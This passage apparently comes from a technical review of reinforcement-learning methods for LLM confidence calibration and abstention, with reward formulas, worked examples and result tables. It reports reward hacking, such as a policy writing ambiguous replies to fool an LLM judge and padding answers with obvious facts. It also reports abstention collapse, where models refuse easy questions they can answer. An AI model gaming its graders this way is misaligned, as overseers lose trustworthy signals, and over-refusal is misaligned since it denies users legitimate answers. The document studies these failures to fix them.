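Even if the gradients did conflict, some changes would still improve calibration without hurting accuracy. In the example, the policy could keep all its answers and state lower confidence after the wrong ones. The theorem is also compatible with the proof that RLCR's reward is highest for a policy that is both accurate and honest, because the theorem describes the next step from an overconfident policy, and training may never reach the best one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly argues that RLCR provides the right incentive, but that limited data, imperfect optimisation or unfamiliar questions can still leave the model miscalibrated.

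### Separate advantages for answers and confidence

A simpler argument for DCPO is that a single advantage per rollout sends a noisy signal to the confidence tokens. In DCPO, the policy writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. The tokens before the marker get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The confidence tokens get their own advantage, which GRPO computes from the reward

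−|c − target|, where target = λ · (group accuracy) + (1 − λ) · R

Here c is the stated confidence, R is 1 or 0 for that rollout, and λ is 0.5 in the main experiments.

The table compares DCPO with RLCR's reward for an invented group of four rollouts, two right and two wrong. Group accuracy is 0.5, so the target is 0.75 after a right answer and 0.25 after a wrong one. Both methods divide by the standard deviation in this example.

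| Rollout | RLCR, all tokens | DCPO, reasoning and answer | DCPO, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, states 0.9 | +1.25 | +1.00 | +0.73 |
| Right, states 0.3 | +0.53 | +1.00 | −0.52 |
| Wrong, states 0.9 | −1.43 | −1.00 | −1.36 |
| Wrong, states 0.3 | −0.36 | −1.00 | +1.15 |

RLCR gives low confidence a negative advantage after a wrong answer, where it is appropriate, and a positive advantage after a right answer, where it is not. Over many samples, RLCR can still teach the model to report its confidence honestly, because it penalises a wrong answer more when the stated confidence is high. DCPO gives the confidence tokens an advantage with the correct sign each time.

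Using the group accuracy makes the target less noisy, since a single rollout can be right by luck. But it also moves the targets for a group's rollouts closer together, which makes it harder for the policy to learn which rollouts are right. When Ma and colleagues used only the group accuracy (λ = 1), average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209. When they used only the rollout's own result (λ = 0), ECE was 0.138 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%.

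DCPO can reward overconfidence because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the policy solves a problem 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target confidence is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Stating 0.7, the true success rate, gives an expected error of 0.21, while stating 0.85 gives 0.15 and so earns a higher reward. The proof that DCPO leads to honest confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward that Ma and colleagues used. Squaring the error would fix this example, because expected squared error is lowest at the average target, which is 0.7.

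### Results and reruns

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR and averaged the results over five mathematics exams. CCGSPG, another method in the comparison, builds token confidence into GRPO's objective.

| Training | Confidence measured | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, asked for a confidence | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
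| CCGSPG | Token | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had the lowest ECE, while RLCR lost 3.9 points of accuracy. That loss is less certain than it looks, because GRPO itself lost 3 points when the prompt asked for a confidence estimate, which its training prompts hadn't done. The average also gives a 30-problem exam the same weight as MATH-500, where RLCR and DCPO tied at 90.2%. The gap between them was largest on AIME24, one of the 30-problem exams, where RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO scored 41.6%.

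Two other results provide better evidence for separate advantages. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLCR scored 28.8% on MATH-500, compared with 36.3% for GRPO and 36.5% for DCPO. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

In September 2026, two groups repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B while testing methods of their own, CREDO and CoCal. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to correctness-only GRPO. (For the CoCal rerun, it is relative to CoCal, which leaves GRPO's training of the policy unchanged.)

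| Comparison | RLCR accuracy (points) | DCPO accuracy (points) | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mathematics | −3.9 | +0.4 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Original, code | −3.2 | +0.1 | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| CREDO rerun, mathematics | −2.4 | +1.6 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| CREDO rerun, code | −2.8 | −0.5 | 0.075 | 0.153 |
| CoCal rerun, mathematics | −9.9 | −5.0 | 0.105 | 0.139 |

RLCR lost accuracy in all five comparisons and was always less accurate than DCPO. DCPO was better calibrated than RLCR only in the original experiments. Each group was promoting its own method and may have tuned it more carefully than the others, but the reruns suggest that DCPO mostly gains accuracy over RLCR by giving up some calibration. The reruns don't refute the results of Damani and colleagues, who used different models and training problems.

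CREDO, from Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, doesn't have the policy write a number at all. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and calculates the confidence as

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

from their probabilities at a fixed position after the answer. Because c is a smooth function of the network's parameters, training can reduce its squared error directly, without sampling numbers and rewarding the better ones. CREDO also gives more weight to rollouts whose outcome differs from the confidence. In one mathematics run it reached 75.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094. Written confidence tends to collapse to a few values, and this limits its use for deciding which answers to trust. On code problems, DCPO's confidence allowed only 10 different cutoffs, compared with 932 for CREDO.

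Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* that DCPO separates confidence tokens from answer tokens but still trains both through the same network, so an update to the confidence can change the answers. Their method, CoCal, instead trains a small separate network to predict from the policy's internal activations whether a response is right, using the rollouts that GRPO already produces. In mathematics, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, compared with AUROCs of 0.857 for RLCR and 0.831 for DCPO. CoCal doesn't change the confidence that the policy itself states, and using it requires access to the model's activations.

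### Changing the objective instead

CAPO, the April 2026 method, keeps one advantage per rollout but changes the objective. It weights pairs of right and wrong responses by how well confidence already separates them. Wang and colleagues prove that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation follows the same gradient as a method that maximises the total lead of right responses over wrong ones in average log-probability. A larger total lead doesn't guarantee a better ranking. If one pair's lead goes from 1.0 to 1.5 and another's goes from −0.1 to −0.4, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.1, but the second pair, which was already in the wrong order, is now further from the right one.

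CAPO minimises the sum of

ln(1 + exp(−d / τ))

over all pairs, where d is the lead and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, the same change raises this loss from 0.93 to 1.22, so CAPO rejects it.

CAPO matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy while improving AUROC, so better ranking doesn't have to reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used confidence to help choose among several sampled answers, the 7B model solved 38.3% of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems after CAPO and 33.3% after GRPO, a difference of about three problems out of 60. CAPO trains the ranking of token confidence without trying to make it equal the chance of being right, so a user still can't read it as a probability. It doesn't train stated confidence.

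RL-ARC, published in October 2026, returns to stated confidence and a combined reward. The policy states two numbers, its confidence in its reasoning (s) and its confidence in its answer (c). To RLCR's reward, Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add a penalty:

right answer: λ₁(c − s)²

wrong answer: λ₂s²

The aim is to discourage high confidence in an answer when the model doubts the reasoning behind it. Some of the effect may come from a simpler source. If both weights equal λ and an answer is right with probability p, the reward is highest when the policy states

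c = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is below p. With λ = 1 and a 50% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 40%. RL-ARC is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule. It favours underconfidence, which can offset the overconfidence that models tend to show on unfamiliar questions.

Lee and Lee trained on Big-Math and tested on six mathematics datasets and six datasets of other tasks. The first three columns of results are for mathematics.

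| Model and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness-only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, correctness-only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
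| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

On other tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower ECE after RL-ARC than after RLCR but the same AUROC, as one would expect if RL-ARC mainly lowered the model's confidence. Qwen3-8B also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR reduced accuracy much more in some models than in others. In mathematics, the loss was 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With RL-ARC, the Llama model's loss was only 2.8 points. This variation between models may explain part of the disagreement over whether a combined reward hurts accuracy.

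### A confidence for every claim

A biography with twenty claims needs twenty confidences, which makes the problem of one advantage per rollout worse. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with its own confidence. They first tried a joint reward for GRPO:

sum over claims of z + 1 − (z − c)² − ε

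where z is 1 if retrieved evidence supports the claim and 0 otherwise, c is the stated confidence, and ε is a fixed charge per claim. About 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right.

Liu and Wang give two reasons. The first is that most claims become correct as training goes on, so high confidence is usually rewarded. The second is that GRPO compares whole rollouts, which contain different claims. Suppose one rollout has nine true claims and one false one, all at 0.95, and another has six true claims at 0.9 and four false ones at 0.3. The second rollout's confidence scores are better, with a total squared error of 0.42 against 0.93. But the first has three more true claims, so its reward is about 2.5 points higher, and GRPO reinforces all its confidence scores, including the 0.95 on the false claim.

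Removing correctness from the reward doesn't solve this. Ten true claims, each stated with 0.95 confidence, have a total squared error of only 0.025, so a rollout can still get a better calibration score by containing easier claims.

The joint reward also encourages the model to pad its answers, which partly confounds the comparison with the staged method. In the main experiments ε was 0.6, so a false claim with zero confidence receives a reward of 0 + 1 − 0 − 0.6 = +0.4.

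The staged method, CURE, trains confidence and factual accuracy one after the other:

1. Fine-tune the model on examples in the required format, then use GRPO to make its claims relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
2. Take a rollout and have a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, correct its confidence scores and the reasoning behind them without changing the claims. Use DPO to make the corrected version more likely than the original.
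3. Use GRPO with a reward of z − 0.6 per claim, and apply it only to the tokens of the claims.

In step 2, the two versions contain the same claims, so confidence is the main difference between them. In step 3, a true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The table shows the results on FactBench, a set of prompts that often lead to hallucinations. All other rows start from the model in the first row.

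| Training | Accuracy of claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 rollouts per prompt | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 16 rollouts per prompt | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 |
| Calibration alone with GRPO, 16 rollouts | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Step 2 (calibration with DPO) | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

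The main benefit was better separation of true claims from false ones. Accuracy was only half a point higher than with the best joint training. Training only calibration with GRPO reached the same ECE as the full method but didn't improve AUROC, so separating the two aims wasn't enough. DPO helped, but it also used the larger model's corrections, and Liu and Wang didn't test how much those contributed.

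On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%, but ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. The original model's confidence came from token probabilities, so the two ECE figures are based on different kinds of confidence. Users can also set a cutoff and remove claims with lower confidence from the final answer. Liu and Wang used a cutoff of 0.8, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

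### Matching expressed doubt to internal doubt

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues aimed instead for what they call faithful calibration, where the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence. They estimated internal confidence from how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly.

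Suppose a model names the same wrong city in every sample. Stating 100% confidence is faithful, because its answer never varies, but it is badly calibrated against the facts. A model that states its average accuracy for every answer has an ECE of zero, but it isn't faithful if it gives some answers more consistently than others. Faithful confidence is therefore only as accurate as the model's internal confidence. If correctness-only training has made a model give its preferred answer 99% of the time when that answer is right 70% of the time, a faithful model will state 99% confidence.

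The method, RLMF (reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback), has the model state a confidence for each sentence. Its reward combines faithfulness with correctness, ordinary calibration and format. After each rollout, the model also predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. If the prediction is f and the measured share is F, then

Z = 1 − (f − F)²

For rollouts with above-average faithfulness, the faithfulness part of the advantage is multiplied by 1 + Z. With F = 0.8, for example, a prediction of 0.7 gives a multiplier of 1.99, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 1.51. Training therefore favours faithful rollouts whose faithfulness the model predicts accurately.

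Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier score in the table compares correctness with internal confidence, not stated confidence.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Same reward without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
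| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Same reward without Z | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The multiplier made a large difference for Qwen3-8B and a smaller one for Llama. RLMF made Llama's stated confidence more faithful, but its internal confidence became a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct than after training without Z.

The choice of training questions also affected accuracy. Liu and colleagues had each model rate how well its expressed confidence matched its internal confidence on candidate questions, then trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen3-8B still reached a faithfulness of 0.76, but its accuracy fell to 23%.

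A second language model then turned the numbers into phrases such as "probably" and rewrote the answer to include them. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Because the rewriting is a separate step, developers can change the wording for a different audience without retraining the policy.

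## Giving credit for "I don't know"

Methods that train stated confidence, such as RLCR, still have the model answer every question. A developer who wants it to say "I don't know" has to give that reply a higher reward than a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, a method they first released in September 2025, do this with three values:

correct answer: +1

"I don't know": 0

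wrong answer: −1

This amounts to a penalty of 1 for errors, so answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Suppose GRPO compares two rollouts, one with "I don't know" and one with a wrong answer. Under a correctness-only reward, both score 0, so both advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-valued reward, they score 0 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

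Right answers in the group can make an abstention's advantage negative. With two right answers, one abstention and one error, the mean reward is 0.25 and the abstention's advantage is −0.30. But the advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, for example, each abstention gets +0.71. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite correct to describe every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention.

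### What TruthRL changed

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Before training | Correctness-only | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
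| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

Correctness-only training nearly eliminated abstention, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments. TruthRL removed most of the errors, but its accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than with correctness-only training. If both versions of a model know roughly the same facts, 12% to 22% of the additional abstentions replaced a right answer and the rest replaced a wrong one. That share is well below 50%, the point at which abstaining stops being worthwhile.

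Wei and colleagues also looked at difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the correctness-only model got nearly all of them wrong. This is weaker evidence that TruthRL distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't, because a model that abstained on every question would have got none of these wrong. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, TruthRL still gave more wrong answers than right ones in all four rows of the table, so under its own scoring rule it would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

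### How abstention can take over

The same three-valued reward can teach a policy to abstain on every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without retrieved documents. Under a correctness-only reward, abstention fell to zero early in training and accuracy then rose steadily. Under the three-valued reward, abstention climbed quickly while accuracy fell. With 64 questions per training step, the policy soon abstained on 100% of questions. Every answer in a group then gets the same reward, so the policy has no signal to learn from. With 128 or 256 questions per step, accuracy still dropped early, but the collapse was less severe.

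Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. Early in training, the policy gets many questions wrong in every rollout. Among the groups of rollouts that affect abstention, the most common kind contained only errors and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such a group. If seven rollouts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each error gets −0.38. The policy therefore learns to stop answering before it has had much chance to find and reinforce right answers.

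Their method, KARL, changes the reward for abstaining according to how the rest of the group did:

1. If at least one of the eight rollouts is right, right answers earn +1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1.
2. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1.
3. In the first half of training, only half the questions use this reward. The others use a correctness-only reward, under which groups of errors and abstentions are silent.
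4. In the second half, all questions use the new reward.

The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on Natural Questions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| Correctness-only | 56 / 44 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| Three-valued reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

KARL kept more right answers than the three-valued reward but also made more errors. This may be partly because KARL has a lower threshold for answering. If the other seven rollouts all attempt a question, abstaining earns +1 only if all seven fail, so an attempt is worthwhile once its chance of success reaches roughly 20%. If each error subtracts 1 point, KARL has the better net score in seven of eight pairings of model and question set. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scores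 2 points and the three-valued reward scores 7.

Both phases of training were necessary. When Gao and colleagues used the new reward from the start, Llama abstained on 50% of questions and its accuracy was 36%. When they rewarded only correctness in the first half, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because there were no abstentions left to reinforce. The method also needs difficult questions. After training on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

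A policy can also exploit credit for abstention without clearly abstaining. When Gao and colleagues had an LLM judge sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, the policy began to write ambiguous responses. The judge could count such a response as right if it contained the correct answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the policy escaped the penalty for errors. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues searched each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only responses without them to the judge.

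### Why the policy may not recover

Developers might expect the KL penalty to prevent total refusal. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, an analysis from August 2026, explain why it may not. They show that a policy can collapse into refusal when three conditions hold:

- Answering every training question would lose reward on average. With a penalty of 1, this means an average accuracy below 50%.
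- Questions share the parameters that determine whether the policy answers, and the signal those parameters read is bounded.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the policy can choose during training.

Under these conditions, training on hard questions lowers the policy's tendency to answer all questions, including easy ones. If each question had its own parameter, the policy would learn to answer the easy ones and abstain on the hard ones.

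Let s be the probability that the policy answers a question, and write it as s = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function and v is a number that training adjusts. If the policy would be right with probability q and errors cost L, the reward pushes v up or down with a force of

s(1 − s) · (q − (1 − q)L)

The KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with a force of

β · s(1 − s) · (v₀ − v)

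where β is the penalty's strength. Both forces contain the factor s(1 − s), which vanishes as s approaches zero. Take an easy question with q = 0.9 and L = 1. When the policy answers it half the time, the reward pushes towards answering with a force of 0.2. When it answers once in a thousand attempts, the force is 0.0008. If the starting model answered 88% of the time, the KL penalty's pull shrinks by a factor of about 56 over the same range.

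The KL penalty also does little to discourage refusing everything. For the same starting model, the divergence is ln(1 / 0.12), or 2.1, so a typical β of 0.001 gives a penalty of only 0.002. By comparison, a policy that answers everything and is right 40% of the time has an average reward of −0.2. RLHF doesn't normally use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which would grow without limit as the policy stopped answering.

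The collapse is easy to miss in training logs because average reward rises as it happens. Answering loses reward on average and refusing scores 0, so the average moves up towards zero as the policy refuses more often.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. The model was right 15–35% of the time on four-fifths of the training questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. The model still got 94–97% of these questions right when forced to answer, so it had not lost the relevant knowledge.

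The reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed it in a control run but kept the KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000. They also used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation can't explain the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly. It began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps, and by the end its average probability of answering easy questions had recovered to 0.65.

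GRPO's normalisation causes a different problem once answers are rare. Suppose seven rollouts abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. A penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from the intended 90% to 50%.

Che and colleagues propose fixing this by no longer rewarding abstention during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward is RLCR's with twice the weight on correctness. When the model is in use, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. With this training, the share of questions that the 1.5B model answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and the 7B model reached 98%. These results rely on a small classifier that estimates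 confidence from the model's internal activations, so it's unclear how well the method would work with confidence that the model writes out.

### Why TruthRL escaped

Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL did not collapse. Its penalty is already 1, so GRPO's distortion of the penalty has no effect. And its training questions, which came with retrieved documents, may have been easy enough that answering earned a higher average reward than saying "I don't know".

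The published figures support the second reason. With documents, Llama was right on 53% of the CRAG test questions it attempted before training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same model was right on only 41% of the Natural Questions it attempted. The two groups used the same KL strength, and the runs that reached total refusal used the same number of questions per step as TruthRL, so those settings can't explain the difference. TruthRL's results without documents fit less well. Qwen was right on 39% of its attempts on CRAG before training, yet afterwards it abstained on 66% of the questions, far from total refusal.

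TruthRL collapsed in one experiment. Wei and colleagues replaced the LLM judge that checked answers during training with a simple rule. The resulting model got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and none right, so it must have abstained on the other 96.4%. A strict rule probably rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, so the model may have lost reward for answering even when it knew the answer.

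### How much credit to give

If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + a) / 2. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 therefore raises the threshold from 50% to 75%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied this credit for two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Before training and without that option, Granite-3.3-2B got 47% of the questions right and Qwen-3-4B 68%. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

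| Credit | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues attribute Qwen's steadier behaviour to its larger size. Che and colleagues' condition offers a more specific explanation. Granite began abstaining on most questions once the threshold exceeded its 47% accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by up to 10 points, but Granite's abstention rate rose by much more than that, from 7% to 78%.

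The same credit can have opposite effects depending on the starting model. On competition mathematics, Granite originally said "I don't know" for 0.03% of problems. After reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.25, it never abstained, because there had been almost no abstentions to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" on problems it had got wrong, and then applied reinforcement learning with the same credit, it abstained on 81% of problems and got only 9% right.

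Wei and colleagues also varied the credit for abstaining, using Llama with retrieved documents on CRAG. Abstention rose from 15% with a credit of −0.5 to 24% with 0 and 34% with 0.5. They conclude that 0 is best because it gave the highest net score, 37.2 compared with 34.7 for a credit of 0.5. But their net score counts abstentions as 0. If each abstention were worth half a right answer, the model trained with a credit of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 compared with 49.2. The best credit therefore depends on how useful an honest "I don't know" is to the model's users.

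### Full credit for admitting doubt

In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues went further in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* and gave "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. Their method, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), has a language model compare each response with retrieved web pages. The response earns 0 if this checker finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1 because it contradicts nothing.

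The table shows how this changed Qwen3-8B's answers to PopQA's factual questions and GPQA's difficult multiple-choice science questions. All figures are percentages of questions. For the last column, Chen and colleagues told the model to give its best guess.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 20.6 |
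| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 |

The last column helps to show whether the model abstained on questions it would have missed. On PopQA, the trained model got 20.6% right when it had to guess and 18.0% when it could abstain, a difference of about 2.6 points. That difference is 5% of the questions it declined, so it would have missed roughly 95% of them. If it had abstained at random, it would have missed 79% of the declined questions. On GPQA, it would have missed about 83%, compared with 51% at random. These estimates assume that the instruction to guess didn't change its answers to the other questions, but they are good evidence that the model tended to abstain on questions it would have missed.

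The reward alone doesn't explain this selectivity, because "I don't know" always earns 1, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.9. The KL penalty makes little difference. If the starting model abstained 1% of the time, the penalty for abstaining every time would be 4.6 × 0.001, or about 0.005, so abstaining would still have a higher expected reward than any answer less than 99.5% likely to be right.

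Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy kept its correct answers because that was the smallest change that would raise its reward. This may be true early in training, but more of it could push the policy further towards refusal. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, and they trained on ordinary user requests instead of short trivia questions. Both choices may have helped prevent blanket refusal.

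### Credit that depends on the question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the credit for each question according to how often the policy gets it right. If p is the share of right answers among the rollouts that attempted the question, the ideal credit in their derivation is

1 − 2p

which is +1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded. Putting this directly into the reward had a side effect. On hard questions, the larger credit raised the group's mean reward and so reduced the advantage of the few right answers. Average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

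TIAR therefore calculates GRPO's advantages from the three-valued reward as usual and then adds 1 − 2p only to the abstentions' advantages. In the group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p is 1/6, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37. The right answer keeps its advantage of 2.12.

GRPO's group mean already makes abstention more attractive on hard questions, although Pan and colleagues argue that the three-valued reward treats all questions as equally difficult. The advantage of abstaining changes sign at p = 0.5, as does TIAR's adjustment, so TIAR strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold. TIAR also increases the advantage of abstaining in groups with only errors and abstentions, the groups that drove the collapse in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

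The reported gains are small. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they shouldn't answer, TIAR did better than the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy. Pan and colleagues ran each version once, for only 20 training steps. Accuracy and abstention quality both collapsed when they added 0.3 times the adjustment, but not when they added 0.5 times or the full amount. This irregular pattern could be due to chance differences between runs.

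## Factual precision rewards and short answers

A model writing a long answer rarely needs to abstain on the whole question, because it can leave out the claims it is unsure of. A reward for factual precision encourages it to leave out too much. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.8, while an answer with a single supported claim scores 1.0.

### Why precision favours saying less

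Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the policy could add one more claim that has a probability p of being supported. Expected precision becomes (S + p) / (T + 1), which is an improvement only if

p > S / T

A new claim therefore raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. Suppose a model could state five claims, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being supported. Stating all five gives an expected precision of 0.79. Stating only the safest raises it to 0.95, but the answer then contains three fewer supported claims on average. Liu and Wang's per-claim reward avoids this problem because its threshold stays at 60% however accurate the rest of the answer is.

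The same inequality implies that a policy can also raise its precision by adding facts that are almost certainly true, whether or not they answer the question. If 8 of an answer's 10 facts are correct, adding ten obvious facts raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9 (18 of 20).

The pressure towards short answers is stronger when a single error reduces the reward to zero. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, ten claims are all right 60% of the time, and twenty claims 36% of the time. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. To preserve detail, it subtracts up to 0.2 from bare answers. Even with the full deduction, a bare answer that is certainly correct earns 0.8, so a detailed answer is better only if it has more than an 80% chance of containing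 no errors. With 15 claims, each would need about a 98.5% chance of being right.

On LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, this training reduced Qwen3-4B's claims per answer from 22.6 to 14.7 and raised precision from 89.9% to 97.3%. Each answer lost about six supported claims and about two unsupported ones. On biographies, where precision had been only 28.7%, the number of claims halved, but supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 per answer. How much useful detail a model loses therefore depends on how accurate it was before training.

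Binary RAR, the method that also gives full credit for "I don't know", had a similar effect. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that it cut the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). However, when the KL penalty was too weak, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers.

### FactTune and FLAME

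The first attempts to train on factual precision used DPO. For FactTune, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, 2023) sampled several answers to each prompt, had GPT-3.5 split them into claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one with the higher precision as preferred. Another version replaced the Wikipedia check with the model's own confidence in each claim, estimated by asking it about the claim 20 times. The table shows the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer.

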